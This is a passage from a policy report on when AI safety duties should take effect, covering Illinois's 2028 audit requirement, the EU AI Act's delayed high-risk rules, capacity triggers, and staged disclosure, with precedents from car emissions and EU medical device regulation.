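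The state may find it hard to tell a thorough audit from a shallow one. DLA Piper points out that no provision gives a state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. The developer decides what to remove to protect trade secrets or security, though it must explain its redactions as far as those concerns allow.

### Pressure on the 2028 date

As of early December 2026, the dates in the Illinois Act had not changed, and news coverage mentioned no lawsuit against it. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies it covers, are unlikely to oppose it. Both endorsed the bill before it passed, according to Zimmermann (2026) in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*.

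Other states have changed their AI laws before the duties took effect. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) reports that California moved the start of its AI Transparency Act from January to August 2026. Colorado replaced its AI Act after xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast. Colorado's governor had reservations about the law from the start, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

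The Justice Department could still sue Illinois. A December 2025 executive order directed the department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In November 2026 it announced a new body that takes over this work and coordinates the department's civil lawsuits on AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

Congress could override the Illinois duty but has not done so. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced in July 2026 and would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas that include third-party audits. Illinois passed its audit duty before the bill was introduced but will not apply it until 2028, so lawyers could argue over whether the duty counts as new.

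In November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, published an outline under which stricter state laws would remain in force. Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, and she may proceed without her Republican co-sponsor, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois audits would probably survive under that version, although Trahan had not released the full text. There may be no federal law before 2028 in any case. Keith reports that at a panel in December, a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate both doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year.

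Illinois lets a developer follow a federal rule instead of the state's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the federal rule must also require audits at least as rigorous as the state's. This condition binds the Illinois agency that approves substitute rules, but Congress could still override the state's audit duty.

Illinois lawmakers could also move the date themselves. The Act does not require anyone to check before 2028 whether enough auditors are ready, so lawmakers may hear about a shortage mainly from companies that want a delay. The governor's new AI Cabinet, a group of experts and state officials that will develop policy proposals through 2027, could give lawmakers a more independent view.

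### Why a missed date tends to move

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why a government may abandon a plan that was the best available when it was made. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences there. But if people build anyway, protecting them becomes the better choice, and people who foresee this build the houses.

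In their two-period model, x₁ is what people do in the first period and π₂ is the policy in the second. People choose x₁ according to the π₂ they expect. A government planning ahead therefore considers both π₂'s direct effect on welfare and its effect through x₁. A government choosing afresh in the second period considers only the direct effect, because x₁ has already happened. It may then prefer a different π₂, even if its goals are the same and it has learned nothing new. Economists call this time inconsistency.

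Suppose a law sets a date for a safety duty to take effect, and preparing for it costs the industry 10 units. When no firm has prepared, enforcing the date makes society lose 50 because useful products leave the market, while postponing it makes society lose 20 through extra accidents. The legislature therefore postpones. Firms that expect this don't prepare, so society loses 20. It would have lost only 10 if firms had expected the legislature to enforce the date.

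In the model, firms also do better when they are late together. A legislature can let one unprepared firm fail if competitors can supply its customers, but it can't easily let most of an industry fail. American regulators repeatedly postponed an audit requirement for small listed companies, and the EU has moved the dates for high-risk systems in its AI Act.

A postponement is not always a sign of time inconsistency. If a pandemic closes the test laboratories, a legislature that had foreseen the closure would have chosen a later date in the first place. A postponement can be a sign of time inconsistency when firms are unprepared because they expected an extension and chose not to prepare.

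In Illinois, enforcing the date would do the public little harm, because a developer that skips its audit faces only a fine and its models stay on the market. The legislature therefore has less reason to back down than in the example. But such a small fine also gives developers little reason to prepare. Threatening to take a model off the market would be a much stronger incentive, but lawmakers would find that threat harder to carry out if millions of people relied on the model.

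### Car emissions after 1970

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set limits that carmakers did not yet know how to meet. Congress required 1975 models to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel) than 1970 models, and 1976 models to emit 90% less nitrogen oxides than 1971 models. Manufacturers risked a penalty of up to $10,000 for each car they sold without the required certificate, more than most cars cost at the time.

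The Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the limits for one year under four conditions. The delay had to be essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare, and the company had to have tried in good faith to comply. The company also had to show that effective technology was not available in time, and a study by the National Academy of Sciences must not have indicated otherwise.

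Several manufacturers applied in spring 1972, and William Ruckelshaus, who headed the EPA, refused them in May. The most promising technology was the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust system that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. The EPA took results from test cars, adjusted them for expected conditions such as fuel with less lead, and predicted that 1975 cars could comply.

The manufacturers sued. In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the EPA had not adequately shown that its predictions were reliable, especially as the Academy had concluded that the technology was not yet available. The judges also considered mistakenly refusing a delay a greater risk than granting an unnecessary one. A mistaken refusal might stop a major manufacturer from selling cars and eliminate many jobs, while an unnecessary delay would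 make the air somewhat dirtier for a time. They sent the decision back to the EPA.

In April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the extra year but set interim limits for 1975. The national limit was 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons per mile, compared with 0.41 grams under the original duty. California's limit was 0.9 grams, which he expected to bring converters into use there first. General Motors fitted them to nearly all its 1975 cars nationwide, partly because engineers could then tune the engines to use less fuel. The EPA had ordered large petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel by July 1974, since lead ruins the catalyst.

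The full limits took much longer. The EPA postponed the nitrogen oxide limit in July 1973, Congress postponed all three in 1974, and the EPA allowed another delay for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in 1975. Congress rewrote the schedule in August 1977, when manufacturers were about to start building 1978 models that did not comply.

| Pollutant | Original limit | Original model year | What happened |
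|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 grams per mile | 1975 | In force from 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 grams per mile | 1975 | In force from 1981, with waivers for some models |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 grams per mile | 1976 | Replaced by 1.0 grams from 1981; a 0.4 gram limit phased in from 1994 |

The deadline brought in the converter roughly on time, even though the government repeatedly moved the date for the full limits. David Gerard and Lester Lave, in *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (2005), emphasise the EPA's credibility as an enforcer and the competitive pressure on manufacturers to invest. The interim limits helped preserve that credibility, because manufacturers still had to make much cleaner cars in 1975.

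### Medical devices after 2017

The EU adopted its Medical Device Regulation in 2017, after a French company sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone. The Regulation required stronger clinical evidence and closer supervision. For most devices above the lowest risk class, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to assess products before sale. The notified bodies had to reapply for designation under stricter rules.

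The Regulation was due to apply from May 2020, and certificates issued under the old rules could last until May 2024. Fewer than twenty notified bodies had been designated under the new rules by the original start date. There were 36 by January 2023, when the European Commission proposed a longer transition. The Commission reported in its proposal that, by October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, about one for every four applications.

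The Commission also counted 22,793 certificates still valid under the old rules, of which 17,095 would expire between January and May 2024. At their pace at the time, notified bodies would have issued only about 7,000 new certificates by then. Old and new certificates do not correspond one for one, but that does not explain such a large gap.

The EU changed the dates three times:

- In December 2019, a formal correction to the Regulation gave some low-risk devices that needed a notified body for the first time until May 2024.
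- In April 2020, the EU moved the general start date to May 2021 because of the pandemic.
- In March 2023, it extended the transition for devices with old certificates to December 2027 for most implants and other high-risk devices, and to December 2028 for the rest.

The 2020 delay was a response to an unforeseen event. The 2023 extension looks more like time inconsistency, although the shortage of notified bodies was real. In June 2022 a group of national regulators had urged manufacturers to complete the transition on time, and seven months later the Commission proposed giving them more time. The EU acknowledged in the 2023 law that the extension was needed because notified bodies still lacked capacity and many manufacturers were not sufficiently prepared.

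### Why one deadline produced more capacity

The carmakers lacked the means to comply, but testers could already run a car on rollers and measure its exhaust in grams per mile, so manufacturers knew exactly what they had to achieve. They also faced the penalties and controlled much of the research that could solve the problem. Outside suppliers had a clear target too. Engelhard developed catalysts and Corning made the ceramic core that held them, both hoping to sell to an entire industry.

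The main obstacle for device makers was a shortage of verification capacity, which was largely outside their control. A manufacturer could prepare a perfect application and still wait more than a year for an assessment. Only officials could designate more notified bodies, and the threat of a manufacturer losing its certificate did not make those officials work faster. The shortage does not excuse every manufacturer, because some applied late.

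The governments also handled the delays differently. The EPA secured a supply of unleaded fuel, which carmakers could not do themselves, and replaced the suspended limits with weaker ones that still required progress. The EU's 2020 postponement required no comparable progress from manufacturers. The EU corrected this in 2023 by giving extra time only to manufacturers that applied to a notified body by May 2024 and signed an agreement with one by September 2024.

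Illinois is closer to the medical device case because it lacks auditors and audit standards. Its task is far smaller because it has a handful of developers to audit instead of thousands of manufacturers. Developers can also pay for trial audits, which would help a new audit firm grow. But they cannot credibly set the standard for judging themselves, and the state has not made anyone responsible for setting it.

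Because the audit standard is vague, Illinois could also keep the 2028 date and accept shallow audits, an option the EPA did not have. A car's emissions could be measured against the EPA's limit of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile, so relaxing the limit required a public decision. An auditor who interviews a few managers and reads the company's documents might still claim to have followed "best practices". Lawmakers could then believe that the deadline had worked even though auditors had verified very little.

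### Who bears the cost of an extension

Extending a deadline puts firms that prepared for it at a disadvantage. A device maker that paid for new clinical studies and obtained its certificate by 2023 had to compete with rivals that could keep selling under old certificates for years. If it expects another extension next time, it has a reason to wait too.

The judges in *International Harvester* saw this problem in 1973. Ford appeared to be ahead of its competitors, and the judges feared that it would lose out as a result. If the government refused a delay in 1973 but relaxed the limits in 1974 because another large manufacturer was not ready, Ford would already have paid for equipment to meet the stricter limits. The judges treated this as a reason to grant a delay early. A government that expects to relax a requirement does less harm to well-prepared firms if it does so before they spend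 money to comply.

The counterargument in the medical device case is that strict enforcement would have harmed patients. Thousands of certificates would have expired within a few months, and hospitals could have lost devices they could not replace. Many of those devices had been used for years without known problems. Fairness to manufacturers that had prepared is a weak reason to deprive a surgeon of a working implant. But delay also puts patients at risk, because some devices stay on sale without the stronger evidence that the Regulation was meant to secure.

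A legislature can reduce the unfairness to firms that complied without taking other firms' products off the market. The 2023 extension does not cover devices whose design or purpose changes significantly, so manufacturers with new certificates have more freedom to improve their products. In 1977, Congress allowed manufacturers of heavy lorries that missed certain emission limits to keep selling them if they paid a penalty, and it told the EPA to set the penalty so that firms that had complied would not be at a competitive disadvantage.

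Illinois could combine these ideas if it ever needs to delay its audits. It could give extra time only to developers that had hired an auditor and handed over their records by January 2028, and charge them at least what a completed audit would have cost, so that they would save nothing by waiting.

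## Duties that start when the means of checking exist

A legislature that can't predict when standards and auditors will be ready may prefer to leave the start date open. With a capacity trigger, a duty begins only after an official finds that the means of complying or checking exist. The EU considered such a trigger in 2026 for the high-risk duties in its AI Act but chose fixed dates.

### How a capacity trigger works

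The law states a condition, such as the publication of a standard or the accreditation of ten auditors, and names the official or body that decides whether the condition holds. It allows a lag between that finding and the start of the duty so that firms can apply the new standard or book an auditor. It may also set a backstop date, when the duty begins even if nobody has made the finding. It should specify whether the official or body can withdraw the finding, because tests that work on today's models may fail on later ones.

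If F is the date of the finding, L the lag and B the backstop, the duty starts on

D = the earlier of (F + L) and B.

If the official never makes the finding, the duty begins on B. Without a backstop, it never begins.

In the earlier example, the risk becomes serious in January 2027 and checking becomes possible in January 2028. If an official needs three months to confirm that checking is possible and the lag is six months, a trigger without a backstop starts the duty in October 2028, 21 months after the risk became serious. If the duty had already been in force, auditors could have begun checking it in January 2028, after 12 months. The trigger spares firms a duty that nobody can check, but it delays the start of a checkable duty by nine months. A backstop of July 2028 would reduce the wait to 18 months.

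With a capacity trigger and no backstop, the duty also doesn't start if officials do nothing, so someone has to argue for starting it. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set the opposite default, and carmakers had to argue for a delay.

### Europe's missing standards

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts high-risk AI systems into two groups. The first is stand-alone systems used in fields such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The second is AI built into products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as some medical devices. Suppliers of both have duties on data quality, documentation, human oversight and robustness, which were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI in products. General-purpose models have a separate timetable.

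The EU relies on harmonised standards to turn such broad duties into technical requirements. Expert committees at European standards organisations write these standards at the Commission's request. By late 2025 the standards for high-risk AI were behind schedule. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) also reported delays in designating national authorities and the bodies that assess products. It warned that starting the duties on time would raise costs for businesses and public authorities and slow innovation.

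Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge, said the purpose of the delay was to have standards, specifications and guidelines ready before the duties applied. She denied that the EU was "backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

### The trigger that the Commission proposed

The Commission proposed in November 2025 that the duties begin after it had formally decided that support for firms was adequate. They would apply to stand-alone systems 6 months after that decision, or on 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to products 12 months after it, or on 2 August 2028 at the latest. The Commission's explanation of the mechanism did not mention withdrawing the decision.

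The following dates show how the formula would have worked.

| Date of the finding | Stand-alone systems | AI in products |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | 1 August 2027 | 1 February 2028 |
| 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 2 August 2028 (backstop) |
| No finding | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 2 August 2028 (backstop) |

If a finding came on 1 September 2027, the six-month period would end on 1 March 2028. The backstop of 2 December 2027 comes first, so suppliers of stand-alone systems would get only three months' notice. Any finding after 2 June 2027 would leave their start date unchanged. The corresponding cutoff for products is 2 August 2027.

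The condition was loose. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), a law firm's guide, quotes the draft as requiring "adequate measures in support of compliance". According to the European Commission, these might include harmonised standards, guidelines, or common specifications, which are technical requirements it can adopt itself. On that wording, the Commission could have issued guidelines, found them adequate and started the duties before any standard was finished.

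The Commission had also justified the delay partly by saying that national authorities and assessment bodies were not in place, but its condition for ending the delay did not require them to be. A firm might therefore have known exactly what to do while its country had no authority ready to check. This matters most for stand-alone systems, because biometric systems are the only ones in that group on the Act's list of system types for outside assessors. Checks on a hiring tool or an exam-marking system depend mainly on national authorities that inspect products on the market.

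### Why Parliament and Council fixed the dates

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes a split among businesses over when the duties should start. SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted the duties tied to both harmonised standards and official guidance. Two telecommunications associations wanted a full year after the standards were in place. The European branch of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, wanted fixed dates, the same two that the Commission had proposed as backstops.

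Consumer and civil society groups mostly opposed any delay. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, thought the proposals as a whole went far beyond targeted changes. In the earlier consultation, many small firms had asked more for guidance and simpler compliance than for changes to the law, which suggests that a lack of support troubled them more than the start date did.

The Council backed fixed dates on 13 March 2026. Two parliamentary committees did the same five days later, voting 101 to 9 with 8 abstentions. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators had hoped to finish in April but disagreed over AI in products. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reported the provisional agreement in May.

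The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the two backstop dates the start dates. Its recitals, which explain the purpose of the law, cite legal certainty and the need to avoid further delays. Under the recitals, the Commission should also have support measures in place "in due time".

A trigger with a backstop starts the duties sooner than a date fixed at the backstop if the standards are early, and on the same day if they are late. By choosing fixed dates, Parliament and Council therefore gave up the only part of the proposal that could have shortened the delay. For stand-alone systems, the trigger could have shortened it by at most about ten months, since the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 and a finding on that day would have started the duties on 27 January 2027.

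In return, firms gained certainty about the date, though the uncertainty under the trigger is easy to overstate. Until June 2027, a supplier of stand-alone systems would always have known that the duties were at least six months away. A fixed date does not guarantee suppliers any time between the publication of a standard and the start of the duty. If the standards appear in November 2027, suppliers will have a few weeks to apply them, far less than the year the telecommunications associations wanted.

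The European Commission carried out no impact assessment, arguing that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". But Parliament and Council chose a different option within months. By comparing the two designs, the Commission could have estimated how likely the standards were to be ready before June 2027, which largely determines whether the trigger was worth having. Niestadt reports that the Commission estimated the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million in administrative costs, a figure that leaves out any harm to the public from the delay.

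### Eight months of guessing

The amendment entered into force six days before the original duties were due to start. From November 2025 until then, firms had to prepare for August 2026 knowing the date would probably move. William Fry advised clients to keep working on compliance because it was not clear that the proposal would pass.

Some firms evidently stopped preparing. In Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort* ("The delay of the AI Act is a gift. Don't throw it away"), a member of the committee writing the standards describes compliance teams shelving their plans and clients asking whether to cancel training after Parliament voted for the delay. The writer warns that the standards will make compliance clearer but no easier, so firms that wait until 2027 will still have most of the work to do. The writer is a consultant who sells compliance advice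 and so has an interest in saying this, but also knows from the committee what the drafts require.

This is another case of time inconsistency, and well-prepared firms had again spent money preparing for a deadline that moved. The Commission's trigger might have reduced the problem if the original Act had included it in 2024, because firms would have known in advance what would move the date and how far. Instead, the Commission proposed it nine months before the deadline, which gave firms another possible change to guess about.

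### Deadlines for officials

The amendment also sets deadlines for some of the support that firms need. The Commission must publish guidelines on combining the AI Act with existing product safety rules by 1 August 2027, a year before the duties on products begin. Guidance on monitoring systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties on stand-alone systems begin. For the standards, the recitals contain only a call for timely work, and the Commission does not control how fast the standards committees finish.

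Other changes add verification capacity more directly. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises many systems built on general-purpose models, can order a company to give it access to a system and to keep the data and documents needed for an investigation. It can also appoint outside experts and auditors. These powers address the problem of access, but the office still needs staff to use them. In its original proposal, the Commission estimated that the office's new tasks would require the equivalent of 53 full-time staff and that it could move only 15 from other work.

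For AI in products, the amendment lets some existing notified bodies examine AI systems without a designation under the AI Act. This permission expires 18 months after 27 July 2026, in January 2028, about six months before the duties on products begin. It could help manufacturers who seek an early assessment, but the notified bodies will apparently need the new designation before demand is likely to peak. The EU's medical device reform ran into a similar shortage of designated bodies.

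### Systems already on sale

Delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems may mean that some products never have to comply. A system already on the market when the duties begin has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly.

Suppose a company first sells a hiring tool in October 2027. Under the original timetable, the tool would have had to meet every high-risk duty from its first sale. Under the new one, it goes on sale two months before the duties begin, so the company can keep selling it to private employers indefinitely without meeting those duties, as long as its design stays the same. The postponement therefore extends the exemption to products first sold during the additional sixteen months. A finding on 1 February 2027 under the Commission's trigger would have ended that period four months sooner.

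The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals that if a supplier lawfully places one unit of a model on the market before the duties begin, later units of the same model are exempt too. A company could therefore sell one unit in November 2027 and thousands more after the duties begin. However, suppliers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes.

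Some exemption is reasonable. Without one, a hospital or a small manufacturer might lose a system that works well because its supplier can't afford to reassess it. The exemption may also soon cover fewer systems, because companies revise AI products often. But the recitals don't specify whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change in design. The exemption also gives suppliers a reason to avoid improvements. If a redesign would make the hiring tool fairer but bring it under the full duties, the supplier may leave the tool as it is.

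A legislature could keep the benefit and limit this incentive by ending every legacy exemption on a stated date, as the EU has done for public authorities. It could also exempt only units already sold, so that customers could keep their systems but suppliers would have to meet the duties before selling more.

### The standards in December 2026

On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's office announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* that the Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, had pressed the Commission over how the standards organisations develop the EU's AI standards. More openness could expose undue influence by companies, but extra rounds of consultation might slow the drafting.

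National authorities were also behind. Andres Ojaver, a legal consultant who teaches AI and data protection at Tallinn University of Technology, blamed the postponement on slow progress on standards and institutions that weren't ready. In the news agency Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026), he said member states were still setting up their market surveillance authorities in October. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together commercial and non-commercial interests, adopted its rules of procedure only at its second meeting on 16 November.

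If the Commission's trigger had become law, the Commission would have been unlikely to make a well-founded finding by December 2026. It would have had until June 2027 to bring forward the duties on stand-alone systems. Dropping the trigger may make little difference, but only because the standards are so late. The greater danger is that they will still be unfinished in autumn 2027, when the EU would face the same choice as in 2026 between enforcing duties without standards and moving the date again.

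### A trigger based on an automated tool

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a January 2026 working paper from the Institute for Law and AI, proposes an "automatability trigger", under which a safety duty would begin once AI tools could do most of the work of complying with it at an acceptable price. The paper's two authors place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over regulating AI. The proposal offers something to both sides, because lawmakers can pass a duty now and companies know that it won't apply while compliance is expensive.

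The paper illustrates this with a bill that would fine anyone who exported certain dangerous models' weights without permission. The bill would cover a model if its training used more than $10 million of computing and if, compared with using the internet alone, the model raised the chance of successfully engineering a pathogen by 50%, or cut the cost by 50%, for someone without advanced training in synthetic biology. Testing whether a model gives that much help currently takes a lot of work by human experts, which a small company may be unable to afford.

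The bill would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that a suitable automated tool existed. The tool would have to

- decide whether the bill covers a model, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each;
- be available to all affected firms on fair terms for no more than $10,000 per evaluation;
- give a summary that people can easily understand and review.

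The paper offers these figures as examples for lawmakers to adjust. They are still worth testing, because a 1% error rate sounds stricter than it is. Suppose developers run the tool on 1,000 models and the bill covers five of them.

| | Tool says covered | Tool says not covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 covered models | about 5 | about 0 |
| 995 other models | about 10 | about 985 |

The tool flags about fifteen models, and about two-thirds of those flags are wrong. The false positive rate would have to be about 0.06% for only one in ten flags to be wrong.

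The tool would still be useful, because human experts would have to examine fifteen models instead of a thousand, and the required summary would help them. Filtering models first by the amount of computing used in training would be easy, since developers know roughly how much they spent on training, and it would reduce false alarms. If only 100 of the models used enough computing to qualify and all five covered models were among them, the tool would produce about one false alarm for every five correct flags. But the law would need a rule for what a developer may do while a flagged model awaits review, and the sample text has none.

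At a 1% false negative rate, the tool would miss about one covered model in a hundred. A miss could put the weights of a model that helps people make pathogens beyond anyone's control, whereas a false alarm delays an export. The sample text sets the same limit for both errors, but lawmakers who take that risk seriously would set a much lower limit for misses.

### Proving that the tool works

It would also be hard to show that a tool meets the 1% limit on misses. Even if the tool caught every covered model in a test, the test would have to include about 300 of them to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%. (A tool with a 1% miss rate catches all of n models with probability 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches 299.) Only five exist in the example, and a tool that catches all five could still have a miss rate as high as 45% at the same level of confidence.

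Evaluators could create more test cases by training or modifying models to help with pathogens, but they would have to make hundreds of dangerous models to test the tool. They could use weaker models instead, but a tool that works on those may not work on the most capable ones. Experts would also have to establish the right answer for every test case, using the slow evaluations that the tool is meant to replace.

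The Secretary of Commerce would therefore have to rely on judgement as much as on measured error rates. The sample text allows for this by leaving the decision to the Secretary's "reasonable discretion". But two reasonable officials could reach opposite decisions about the same tool, and the law would be in force under only one of them.

The tool would show only whether the bill covers a model, and a regulator could run it as easily as the developer could. To find out whether somebody had exported the weights, the government would still need access to the company's records or some other way to detect a copy.

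The tool might even add to the danger. According to a footnote in the paper, someone trying to train a model to engineer pathogens could use the tool as a reward signal, keeping whichever changes it rated as more dangerous. The condition that every affected firm can buy the tool makes this misuse easier. A government could instead run the evaluations itself and limit how many each developer may request, but it would then have to protect the developers' weights.

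### A trigger with no backstop

The sample text has no backstop date, although the paper concedes that dangerous capabilities may arrive before the tools. It says that whether to use such a trigger depends on how lawmakers weigh regulating too late against regulating too soon. Without a backstop, even a very dangerous model could not start the duty by itself. Some duties would never start, because no tool can automate them. One of the paper's examples is a rule that developers wait six months before distributing the weights of their most advanced models, a delay that better AI can't shorten.

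The trigger is meant to guarantee that firms never pay more than a set price to comply. A backstop that started the duty in January 2029 would break that guarantee if no tool were available at that price by then. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to cap companies' costs or how long the public waits for the duty to take effect.

A subsidy could ease the conflict. The paper suggests one for smaller developers that use the tool, and a government could extend it to expert evaluations after the backstop date by paying whatever they cost above $10,000. Small firms would keep most of their protection from high costs, and the duty would still begin. Taxpayers could face a large bill if many models needed testing, but the expense would give the government a reason to help develop the tool.

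The sample text also has no provision for withdrawing the finding. If later models could fool the tool, the fine would remain in force, but firms would no longer have a cheap, reliable way to tell whether it applied to them. Suspending the duty would be worse in one respect, because models that defeat the test may be among the most dangerous, and a developer would benefit from training a model that the tool gave the wrong result for. The law could instead keep the duty in force and require an expert evaluation until a better tool existed.

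### Who gains from a late finding

Under a trigger, a firm that is not ready for a duty gains a month for each month the finding is delayed, as long as F + L falls before B. Once F + L falls after B, the firm gains nothing from further delay. In the EU example, suppliers of stand-alone systems would have benefited from a later finding until 2 June 2027. After that date, the backstop would have fixed the start at 2 December, and each further week without standards would have left suppliers less time to prepare. They would then have had a reason to want the standards finished. Fixed dates, which Parliament and Council chose, have the advantage of giving suppliers that reason from the beginning.

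This works only if firms believe the backstop will hold. The EU has already postponed its high-risk duties once because standards were missing, so a company might reasonably conclude that missing standards in 2027 would lead to another extension. It would then still have an interest in delay after June.

Large companies can also influence the pace. TRT World mentions media reports that American and European technology firms lobbied the EU to ease the Act. According to Niestadt, Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel complains that writing guidelines for the Act takes too long and favours established companies. None of this shows that anyone slowed the standards on purpose, since technical rules for a fast-changing technology are difficult to write even when everyone wants to finish.

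The automatability trigger is more exposed to this problem because its condition includes a price. Frontier developers are among the organisations best able to build a tool that detects dangerous biological capabilities. If one of them owned the only adequate tool and charged $10,001 per evaluation, the law would not take effect. A government could reduce this risk by paying for a rival tool. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* suggests several ways to do this, including subsidised computing, early access to restricted AI systems, and advance market commitments, in which a buyer promises to pay for a product that does not yet exist.

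Other businesses would gain from an early finding. A company that sells compliance tools would have a captive market if the state approved its product, an audit firm would get clients, and a developer that has already prepared would see its rivals bear the same costs. Their lobbying could offset that of unprepared firms, but it could also lead an official to approve a tool that doesn't work well enough.

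The officials who make the finding have their own interests. The Commission would have judged whether its own guidelines were adequate. An official who starts a duty too early will hear from the affected companies, while the people harmed by a late start may never know that an earlier finding could have protected them. In the American example, an administration that disliked the law could choose not to look for a tool, since the sample text sets no deadline for the Secretary to consider the question.

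A legislature could reduce these problems by giving the decision to a body that neither writes the standards nor sells the tools. It could require that body to publish a decision every six months, with reasons and a list of what is still missing. If a standard were missing, people would know which committee to press. A court could review a published refusal more easily than an official's failure to decide.

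## Starting with the easiest checks and the largest firms

If lawmakers don't want to wait until compliance can be fully verified, they can impose part of a duty now and the rest later. They can require disclosure before audits, start with the largest firms, or make the duty binding before penalties begin.

| Staged by | First step | What it buys | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Firms publish their safety plans and results | Specific claims that insiders, courts and later auditors can test | Whether the claims are true |
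| Size | The duty covers only the largest firms | Scarce auditors have few firms to examine, and methods can improve before others join | Every firm below the threshold |
| Enforcement | The duty binds, but the regulator cannot yet punish anyone | Time for firms and the regulator to learn | Firms that ignore the duty in the meantime |

### Disclosure before audits

Accountants already grade checks by how thorough they are. At the lowest level, a company discloses information about itself and no outsider examines it. For limited assurance, an auditor makes enquiries, runs simple tests and reports that she found nothing to suggest the disclosure is wrong. For reasonable assurance, she collects enough evidence to state that the disclosure is right in all important respects. The AI Assurance Levels apply the same idea to AI developers.

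California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires only disclosure. According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), a large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk, protects unreleased weights and governs its own use of its models. Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer breaks its own framework.

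*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that California's legislators amended their bill in July 2025 to require developers to hire an outside evaluator, then removed the requirement from the final text. New York's legislators removed a similar requirement from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator, so a developer that didn't use one can comply by saying so.

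Disclosure turns vague assurances into specific promises, so insiders can expose a breach more easily. But suppose a framework promises that experts will test whether each model can help with biological weapons before it is released, and the company has two experts spend an afternoon on it. The company can truthfully report that experts tested the model, and readers may not be able to tell whether the testing took an afternoon or two months. The state will start publishing summaries of incident reports by January 2027, but it will anonymise them, so the public won't be able to connect an incident with the framework that failed to prevent it.

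California's SB 53 sets no date for a later audit. A state agency must review the law's definitions every year, which could change which companies the law covers but not how thoroughly anyone checks them. Illinois then passed a similar law that also requires an audit from 2028. California's law may have made that requirement easier to add, because developers already had the documents an auditor would examine.

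### The EU's cancelled move to reasonable assurance

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 required large companies to report on environmental and social matters, with limited assurance from the start and a deeper check, called reasonable assurance, planned for later. The Commission was to adopt standards for reasonable assurance by October 2028, but only after assessing whether auditors and companies could manage it. It would then set the start date, with no deadline that applied regardless of capacity. The EU later removed the planned move to reasonable assurance from the law.

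The EU cancelled the step well before that assessment was due. In February 2025 the Commission proposed dropping it to spare companies a future rise in assurance costs, and the simplification directive adopted in February 2026 did so. Limited assurance will remain the required level unless the EU legislates again. The directive also moved the Commission's deadline for adopting limited assurance standards from October 2026 to July 2027, and it restricted reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in revenue. The Commission had estimated that its own, milder proposal would exempt about 80% of the companies covered.

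The first companies published their reports only in 2025, so the EU had about a year of experience with limited assurance, and no common standard for it, when it decided against anything deeper. The complaint about cost was serious, because companies had to collect a lot of new data, some of it from suppliers who had never measured it. But most of that cost came from the reporting itself. The EU could have reduced it by requiring fewer figures, and still assessed in 2028 whether those figures needed a stronger check.

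### Large American companies first

The United States phased in an audit requirement by company size after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of listed companies to assess their internal controls, the procedures meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to examine those controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission applied the audit requirement first to larger companies, for financial years ending from November 2004 onward.

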